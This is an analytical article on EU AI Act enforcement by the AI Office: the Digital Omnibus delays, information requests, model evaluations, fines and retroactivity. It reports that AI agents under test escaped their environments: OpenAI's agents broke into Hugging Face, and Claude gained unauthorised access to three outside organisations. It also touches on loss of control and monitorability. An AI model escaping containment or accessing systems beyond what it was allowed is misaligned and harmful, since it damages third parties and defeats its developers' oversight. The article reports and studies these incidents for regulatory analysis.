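The daily penalties can be up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, or about €27 million a day, the limit is roughly €1.4 million a day.

Most of the leading developers are American, and the inspections cover only premises in the EU, so inspectors will often find a sales or legal office rather than the engineers who built the system. The daily penalties are likely to be more useful, since they do not depend on where the company keeps its records.

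The Office must publish its decisions on binding commitments, breaches and penalties, and name the companies. Companies can see much of the Office's file, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a penalty.

These powers are in some ways stronger than those over the models, since Articles 88 to 94 do not provide for inspecting premises and Article 101 has no daily penalties. The Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the Act as a whole, so documents from an inspection about a chatbot could probably be used as evidence in a case about the model inside it. A company would have good grounds to object if the Office opened the chatbot case only as a pretext for investigating the model.

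For now, the Office has few rules to enforce with these powers. A chatbot has to avoid the banned practices, identify itself as AI and mark its output, but the much longer list of high-risk duties does not apply until December 2027. The later start may help, because the Office has few staff.

### Other changes for model developers

The amended Article 56(6) no longer lets the Commission give the Code of Practice "general validity". The Act did not explain what this status would have meant for companies that had not signed, but it could have made the Code a benchmark that a company like Meta would have found hard to ignore. In practice little has changed, because the Commission had assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025 but had not given it general validity. The Commission also keeps a stronger power under Article 56(9), which allows it to set common rules for all providers if it finds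 a code inadequate.

Under the new Article 4a, model developers may use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in a model. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.

The other change in the Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that breach Article 25(4). That article requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and technical access it will provide. The change will begin to matter in December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply to the first group of systems.

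### One company's calendar

The American company in the earlier example released a model with systemic risk on 1 September 2025. Suppose it also sells an older model that has been on the EU market since March 2025, and a chatbot launched in 2024 that can write text and make images. It plans to add a separate version of the chatbot that ranks job applicants.

| Date | Models | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
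| 2 February 2025 | – | The original bans and the duty to train staff about AI apply |
| 1 September 2025 | The new model must meet all its obligations on release | – |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate the company and fine it over the new model | The chatbot must tell users that it is AI; the AI Office can use its new powers |
| 2 December 2026 | – | The chatbot must mark its output and have safeguards against making intimate images of people without their consent |
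| 2 August 2027 | The older model must comply | – |
| 2 December 2027 | The company must agree terms with customers that build high-risk systems on its models | High-risk duties apply to the applicant-ranking version, unless it is already on the market |

The AI Office supervises both the models and the chatbot, although their deadlines differ. It also supervises the version for recruiters, because recruitment is not among the exceptions. An employer that uses the tool answers to its national authority. If the company put the chatbot into a medical device, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2028, and a national authority would supervise that product.

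The marking deadline depends on when the company launched the chatbot, not on the date of the model inside it. If the company switched the chatbot to a new model in October 2026, it probably still had until 2 December to mark the output, although a regulator could argue that a chatbot that is different enough is a new system. If the company launched a second chatbot in October, it had to mark the output of that chatbot immediately.

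The ban on intimate images took effect on the same day, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported. A company whose chatbot makes images breaks the ban if intimate images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has no reasonable safeguards against them. The company does not break the ban just because a user produces such an image.

The company can also avoid the high-risk duties by launching the applicant-ranking tool in autumn 2027, before the December date, as long as it does not significantly change the design afterwards. This may be difficult with a chatbot, because developers often change the underlying models. The exemption is more valuable for simpler software that a company can leave unchanged for years.

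### Whether delay was justified

The best argument for postponing the high-risk rules was that companies did not have the technical standards they needed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the European standards bodies had indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, four months after the rules were due to begin. Manufacturers would have had to design their quality controls without the standards, then possibly redo the work. In some countries, they might also have had no functioning authority to consult.

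The requirements had been public since July 2024, and a company could start testing its recruitment software for bias without a finished standard. But a small manufacturer could not easily have judged how much testing was enough. Some delay was therefore reasonable, though the standards bodies and the member states were largely to blame.

AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argued in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that moving the date would create more legal uncertainty. Events in the spring of 2026 partly supported this. Companies that prepared on time spent money early to meet a deadline that was then postponed, while companies that waited saved money, which gives all of them a reason to wait next time. In 2025, before he became one of Parliament's negotiators, McNamara thought a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum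 it needed.

Others worried about the people the Act protects. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that under the Commission's proposals someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. He objected to the whole package, including its changes to data protection. But credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, so the delay leaves borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and longer if the bank's software is exempt as an older system.

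Campaigners also blamed lobbying. According to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. That spending covers far more than the AI Act. It helps to explain the pressure on the Commission but does not show that the delay was wrong. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposal but called for "bolder" changes.

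Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and criticises the Omnibus for making mostly cosmetic changes that only bought Brussels more time. White & Case similarly advised companies that the extension to December 2027 does not materially reduce the work required.

The case for delaying the model rules was weaker, but providers had a fair complaint in July 2025 that the guidance came late, and a postponement of a few months would have been easy to defend. A formal delay would also have been fairer than informal leniency, because companies that published their summaries on time gained no advantage over those that ignored the deadline.

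The companies had asked for a two-year delay, but the Code appeared a week after their letter. Model providers then faced no fines for the first year, which gave them much of the benefit of a delay without a change in the law. By the time Meta repeated the request in March 2026, all the guidance documents had been available for eight months, so a lack of guidance was no longer a good reason for a delay.

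### Proposals since the Omnibus

Between July and early December 2026, there seems to have been no formal proposal to postpone the model rules. Political pressure has mostly been to enforce them. According to Uuk, Virkkunen said in October that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, while critics in Europe complained that enforcement was slow and had limited resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

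The change most likely to affect model providers soon is a new compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can make this change itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Even if the Commission adopted the act in December 2026, the new threshold would probably not apply before March 2027. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to move the dates in Articles 111 and 113, so a further delay would require another full amendment.

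An attempt at such an amendment is still possible. The rest of the digital package, including the changes to data protection law, was under negotiation when the AI part entered into force. The Commission has announced a broader review of EU digital rules, and the companies behind the 2025 letter wanted that review to cover general-purpose models. The next deadline for these models is 2 August 2027. The Omnibus took eight months even as an urgent measure, so the Commission would have to propose a postponement by about the end of 2026 for it to become law in time.

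## What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026

The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over model providers, so since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines. Lawfare describes the first three powers as designed to escalate in sequence, and the AI Office will probably use them in that order. The Act makes only part of this order compulsory. To check whether a provider complies, the Office may evaluate its model only if the information gathered is insufficient, and the Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation. But the Commission can start proceedings for a fine over a missing training summary without evaluating the model.

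### How the AI Office presented the change

The European Commission played down the new powers in its help-desk answer, saying that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The answer describes dialogue as the Office's first tool and the formal powers as a fallback. It does not explain how the Office would decide that a dialogue had failed, or how much time a company would get to fix a problem before the Office used those powers.

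The answer is about providers of the most advanced models, who had been the Office's main partners in the dialogues. A smaller provider may well first hear from the Office through a formal request. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had not sent the first requests to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some. Companies that answer informal questions fully can therefore hope to receive fewer formal requests.

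Researchers and civil-society organisations wanted a firmer start. Before August, they wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency had also called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

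The American government pressed for less enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences. The threat may be one reason the Office prefers dialogue, though its small staff would be enough to explain that preference.

Virkkunen sounded firmer after the first formal requests went out. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted her on 1 September as saying that the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies meet their obligations.

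### Dialogue and requests for information

The Office does not need a particular reason to start a technical compliance dialogue. The term does not appear in the Act, and a company that declines to take part probably breaks no rule, although Article 53(3) obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary when it exercises its powers. The Act does provide for a more formal "structured dialogue", which the Office may open before it asks for information, access to a model or measures, but a provider has no right to one. A structured dialogue has legal consequences that the informal exchanges do not clearly have. An invitation to one restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine, and the Commission can make binding any commitments that the provider offers during it.

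Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask any provider for its required documentation, or for any further information needed to assess its compliance, even without suspecting a breach. It can also ask on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel gives good reasons. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider has to answer, directly or through its EU representative. Its lawyers may reply for it, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

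It is less clear what happens to a provider that ignores a first request. Euractiv reported that the Commission can escalate by sending a second, and that the company then risks a fine if it does not reply. Article 91 does not require a second request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the second request looks like a courtesy. Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". The Omnibus uses similar words for questions that a company may decline to answer, but only in its new articles on AI systems. A model provider that relied on this wording and did not reply would be taking a considerable risk.

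Neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural rules sets a minimum time for answering, but a provider can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the provider's trade secrets. A provider may also have some protection against incriminating itself. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held since *Orkem* (1989) that a company must hand over facts and documents but does not have to give answers that would admit an infringement. The Court would probably apply the same rule here, but no such case has come before it yet.

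### Evaluating a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may do this to assess whether a provider complies, if the provider's information is not enough to tell. It may also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for both evaluations and proceedings for fines. The Act called for implementing acts on these in Articles 92(6) and 101(6) respectively. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had its powers for eight days without this procedure. The gap had little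 effect because the Commission began with requests for information, which do not depend on the regulation. The draft of November 2023 tied the start of fines to these rules, and under it the Commission probably could not have fined anyone until July 2027.

The regulation lets the Commission ask for very deep access to a model. A formal decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and can include minimum requirements for speed and performance, so that a provider cannot frustrate the tests with a slow connection. Depending on the purpose, the Commission can ask for any of the following:

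- use of the model through an API;
- the kind of internal access that the provider's own employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Testers may need only the API to find out whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but they would probably need the weights to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards by retraining it.

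The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see which tests the Commission was running and adjust the model to pass them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with any provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must protect the information they receive. The provider can object if it thinks an expert is not independent or competent enough. The Commission normally selects experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should save time in an urgent case. Qualified people may still be hard to find. Lawfare describes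 the pool of independent evaluators of the most advanced models as very thin, and many of them have probably worked for the companies whose models they would test.

### Requiring changes or withdrawal

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the general duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 93 sets no further condition for withdrawal, but EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission could hardly justify withdrawing a model because its provider filed a form late.

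The article calls all of these requests, but a provider that does not comply can receive a fine, so in practice they are orders.

The first kind of request does not cover the safety duties in Article 55, so the Commission does not seem able to use Article 93 to make a provider improve its testing simply because the testing falls short of those duties. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, or fine the provider for the breach, which makes the safety duties slower to enforce than the documentation duties.

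A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by changing their conduct without a finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the measures do not work. Commitments would suit the AI Office's preference for dialogue and could produce changes faster than a case that ends in court.

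The implementing regulation adds a power to order interim measures, which Article 93 does not mention. The Commission can use it in urgent cases, before it opens proceedings, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement (one that appears justified on first examination), and can go as far as keeping a model off the market. A provider might argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power, because Articles 92(6) and 101(6) allow it to set only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The argument is plausible, but a court would probably hear it only after the Commission had used the power, and by then the measure might have served its purpose.

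*Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the general procedural rights set out in the EU's regulation on market surveillance of products. Under that regulation, authorities must give reasons for their decisions and explain how to challenge them. They must also allow a company at least ten working days to comment before they act, unless the matter is too urgent.

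### Fines

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

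The first of these clearly covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, thinks it likely also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, appointing an EU representative and cooperating with the authorities. This seems right, since a duty to notify would be weak without a penalty.

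The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
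| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The ceiling is therefore higher relative to turnover for small companies. The Act's general article on penalties protects small firms by applying whichever amount is lower, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover, though the requirement that fines be proportionate should prevent this.

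If "the preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as in competition law, a longer investigation can raise the maximum fine for the same breach when a company is growing quickly. A provider whose turnover rose from €5 billion in 2025 to €15 billion in 2026 would face a maximum of €150 million for a decision in 2026 and €450 million for one in 2027.

Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, although Lawfare gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them. The maximum fines are lower than those under the EU's Digital Services Act (6% of turnover) and its data protection law (4%).

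Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. Once it has the findings, the provider can see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see almost the whole file unredacted, as long as they do not share it with their client. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

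The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, starts the period again, up to a total of ten years.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and the scientific panel

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, and it also opened several channels for outside information when the enforcement powers began. Companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves and explain why they qualify. Before closing proceedings it opened because of a complaint, the Commission must hear the complainant. Companies that depend on a model may still hesitate to complain about their supplier.

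The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider submit reports and documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. This may be the more useful channel for the safety duties, because employees are often the only people who know whether a company did the testing it described.

Members of the public have no direct channel for complaints about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so an author cannot use it to report a missing training summary. The Future of Life Institute suggests complaining to a national authority instead, which anyone can do under Article 85. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider where this helps them with their own work. The institute says this reading still needs confirmation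 in practice.

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or counts as having systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

### Whether the Commission can fine failures from the first year

The Act does not state whether the Commission can punish providers now for breaking the rules in the year when it had no power to fine them.

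Paragraph 115 of the guidelines comes closest to an official answer on whether the European Commission will fine a provider for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026. In it, the Commission threatened fines from that date for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This suggests that the Commission meant to spare providers that had corrected their breaches by then, but it is not a promise, because the paragraph does not mention breaches that had already ended. The paragraph also cannot be a complete list of the cases the Commission might pursue, since the Commission can fine a provider that first breaks the rules in 2027.

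The ban on retroactive penalties gives stronger protection. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence when it took place, or more severely than the law allowed at the time. It refers to criminal offences, but the Court of Justice applies the same principle to the Commission's fines in competition cases, and it would have little reason to treat fines of up to 3% of turnover differently. In the first year, failing to publish a training summary was unlawful but carried no penalty, so a later fine for that failure alone would be heavier than the law allowed at the time.

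The Commission could reply that providers knew fines were coming, because Article 101 has been part of EU law since August 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court allowed the Commission to apply a stricter method of calculating fines to older cartels, because companies could reasonably have foreseen it. The Commission could also point out that its implementing regulation allows fines for conduct within the previous five years and does not exclude conduct before August 2026.

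These arguments are weaker than they look. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the power to fine cartels and its legal maximum already applied when the companies broke the rules, and the Commission had only become stricter within that maximum. Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, did not apply at all in the first year. The five-year rule limits how long the Commission can wait, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the scope of the Act. The purpose of the delay also favours providers. Legislators wanted to give them time to adapt, and a year without fines would have helped them little if the Commission could fine them for that year as soon as it ended.

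The Commission can fine a provider whose breach continued after 2 August 2026, at least for the time since that date, despite the ban on retroactive penalties. The duty to publish a summary continues after the release date, so the infringement lasts as long as the summary is missing. Under the implementing regulation, the five-year limitation period for continuing conduct begins only when the conduct stops.

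Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted, which leaves open whether the months before 2 August 2026 can increase the fine. In *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a man's conviction for a new offence of domestic abuse, based on a series of assaults that began before the offence existed. It did so partly because the earlier assaults had already been punishable under other provisions. A missing training summary was not punishable in the first year, so the judgment seems to support leaving those months out.

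Suppose Company A and Company B each released a new model in the EU on 1 October 2025 without a training summary. Company A published its summary on 1 June 2026, but Company B never did. Both otherwise comply.

Company A was in breach for eight months, but the breach ended two months before the Commission's powers began. Paragraph 115 does not put it at risk, and the ban on retroactive penalties very probably protects it. The five-year rule does not help it further, since that period would run until June 2031. The Commission can still ask Company A why the summary was late, because the investigative powers are procedural and can normally cover past events. It can fine Company A if the answer is misleading.

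Company A's protection also depends on whether its June summary is "sufficiently detailed", as the Act requires. If it isn't, the breach never ended. Outside researchers gave poor grades to many of the summaries published so far, so disputes over inadequate summaries could become more common than disputes over missing ones.

Company B was not compliant on 2 August 2026, so the Commission can fine it. If the Commission decides on 1 February 2027, the summary will have been missing for 16 months, but the Commission's powers will have applied for only six of them. The maximum fine is the same whether the Commission counts 16 months or six, but a fine below the maximum might differ. If the Commission calculated the fine in proportion to the duration, counting all 16 months would make it about 2.7 times as large.

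The Commission would be safer counting only the six months. It could still use the earlier months as evidence of intent or negligence, since a company that had owed a summary for ten months before the powers began could hardly claim to have overlooked it. The Commission could also avoid the argument by requesting under Article 93 that Company B publish the summary by a certain date. If Company B ignored the request, that would be a separate ground for a fine, based only on conduct after August 2026.

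OpenAI's situation with GPT-5.2 resembles Company A's, because OpenAI dated its overdue summary just before the Commission's powers began. It will probably face no penalty for the delay, provided the summary is detailed enough. If GPT-5 is a new model under the guidelines, its missing summary puts OpenAI in the same position as Company B.

If a provider should have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk by 16 August 2025 but did so only in December, its breach ended with the notification. A provider that has never notified is still in breach. Breaches of the duties on security and risk assessment are harder to classify. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission could not yet impose fines. But if the break-in resulted from an inadequate risk assessment or poor security, and OpenAI had not corrected this by 2 August, the Commission could probably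 treat the weakness as a continuing breach. It would have to prove that the weakness still existed in August.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will already have all its powers by then, so there will be no period when these providers' obligations apply but the Commission cannot enforce them.

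## The first requests for information and the planned investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, about three weeks after they took effect, by sending formal requests for information to AI companies. By early December it had announced no further action, but it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that both companies had disclosed shortly before the powers took effect.

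### The incidents of summer 2026

Both companies were testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each step. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had left their test environment and broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Soares reported that the company called it an unprecedented security incident. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither company had planned the attacks.

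The extra duties for models with systemic risk are meant to cover this kind of danger. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission included loss of control and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks when it announced the start of enforcement. Providers of such models must also report serious incidents, and according to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. But until 2 August, the Commission could not compel either company to explain what had happened.

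### The requests of August

On 26 August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had made its first formal requests for information that week. The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

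More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published a training summary and developers that had not answered earlier, informal questions on the subject.

On the same day, a Commission spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests and said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Borak writes that the requests cover safety and security as well as training, but does not separate the two groups. Euractiv's version is more plausible, because the safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and probably far fewer than 30 companies have such a model.

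Borak mentions incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The safety questions went well beyond these incidents, and the AI Office could reasonably have asked them even if nothing had gone wrong.

### OpenAI and Anthropic named

The Commission did not name any recipient for six weeks. Virkkunen then told a group of European news agencies in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). None of the Chinese companies has signed the Code of Practice, so formal requests may be the Office's main source of information about them. Requests to them may also be harder to enforce, since a developer that only publishes weights for download can have little or no business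 in the EU.

On the same day, the Commission held a special meeting of the scientific panel. The Commission lists the subjects as incidents of loss of control, "monitorability" (roughly, whether people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop more capable AI. The experts worried that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of a longer Euronews report.

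Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that one topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

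Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests to the two companies as the first test of the Act's limits. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

It is not quite clear when the two companies received their requests. The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those she gave Euractiv in August, which suggests she was describing the same requests. But later reports date the requests to October and describe more specific questions about the details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission may have sent general questions in August and followed up on the incidents in October, or reporters may have dated the requests by when the companies' names became public.

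The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was asking similar questions. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site Axios, reports that on 14 October the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. This makes it harder to portray the EU's requests as hostility towards American companies.

### The planned investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said it could open proceedings in December, although the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

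Both companies have therefore replied to the Office, but their replies are not public. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach, and a case could end with binding commitments or no action. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a fine would take a long time. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law in December 2023, against the social network X, and first fined the company two years later. A case about two specific incidents could be quicker, but the companies are likely to dispute that the AI Act applies to them.

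The Commission does not seem to have ordered interim measures against either company, which suggests that it sees no immediate danger to the public from the models they currently sell.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Both incidents happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market, so on a plain reading the Act did not apply to them.

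Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He also thought it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. This seems right, since the Act defines putting into service as supplying a system to be used for its intended purpose, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

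An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in also affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

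The comparison has little support in the text, though it is intuitive. The Act's scope depends mainly on what a company has released or supplied. Effects on the EU market are part of the definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes the dangers providers must guard against and does not bring an unreleased model within the Act. Competition law does consider effects. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could act against conduct outside the EU if it would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects inside it. But that case concerned where the rules apply, and an American company's testing would still be testing even if it harmed a European customer. The theory would also be weaker against Anthropic if none of the three organisations had a significant connection to the EU.

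Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that term would be difficult to apply to an accident, even one involving an agent on the open internet. The Act defines it as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. An example is a company trying out a recruitment tool with real applicants.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources gave the Commission a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Listing development separately would be odd if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training starts, so the Act covers at least some activity before release. Under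 the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run.

The companies could reply that Article 55 binds only providers, and that a model has no provider until someone places it on the market. On this reading, a company must have assessed the risks from development by the time it releases the model, and a company that never releases the model breaks no rule. A court might well prefer this reading because it gives the word "development" a purpose without contradicting the research exemption. The notification duty would then be a special case that the Act sets out expressly.

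### How the answer depends on the model

Much therefore depends on which models the companies were testing. The Commission generally treats everything a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, so a model that was not on sale under its own name could still count as a later version of one that was.

| Model under test | Strength of the research exemption | What the Commission could examine |
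|---|---|---|
| Later version of a model first released in the EU since 2 August 2025 | Weak, because the model is already on the market | Whether the company met its safety duties during the test |
| Later version of a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Weak, for the same reason | Serious risks, perhaps, but the provider's duties begin only in August 2027 |
| New model that the company later released in the EU | Disputed for the test itself | Whether the risk assessment due by release dealt with the incident |
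| New model not released in the EU | Strong | Little, unless the company also uses the model internally for an essential service |

Suppose a company released a model in the EU in February 2026 and was testing an improved version in July when the agent escaped. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, the company keeps one set of documents for both, and its safety duties continue between releases. A company that relied on this shared lifecycle to publish one training summary for several versions would find it awkward to deny after an accident that the versions share a lifecycle. It could still argue that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 2(8) exempts the testing of each new version.

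The third case may be the most useful to the Commission. If a company's agents break into another organisation in July and the company releases the model in September, the release is not exempt, even if the test was. The Commission can ask how the company took the incident into account before deciding the model was safe enough to sell. Virkkunen said in her October interview that she suspected some of the AI industry's warnings about its own products were marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

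The Commission might also avoid the exemption by focusing on the companies' general practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk and must protect them against theft and misuse. If they test new models on the same infrastructure, an escape could be evidence of weak security for the models already on sale. The broad questions in the first requests would suit such a case.

Timing also makes a fine harder to impose. Both companies disclosed the incidents before 2 August 2026, so the Commission would probably have to show that a failure that led to them continued after that date. A fine for the break-ins themselves therefore looks unlikely, even if the Commission wins the argument about testing. The Commission has a better chance of fining a company that later released a model without taking the incident seriously enough.

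There are reasonable policy arguments both for and against exempting accidents that happen during tests. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market and that such testing is key to reducing risk. If an accident during a test could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, companies might test less ambitiously or be slower to disclose it. But if the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, the Act requires companies to test dangerous capabilities and has no rules for doing so safely. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply, but they mostly deal with damage after it happens.

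So far, the public arguments for applying the Act come from anonymous officials and sources, while Scannell has criticised it under his own name. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to commit to a legal theory, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to rule on it.

### Training summaries and other enforcement

The August copyright requests are the only known enforcement step over missing training summaries. They may have had some effect, since the number of summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list roughly doubled between early August and December. But new releases and a longer search explain part of the increase, and the Lab's count of apparently missing summaries also rose. The Commission has not announced any orders to publish a summary or fines for not publishing one.

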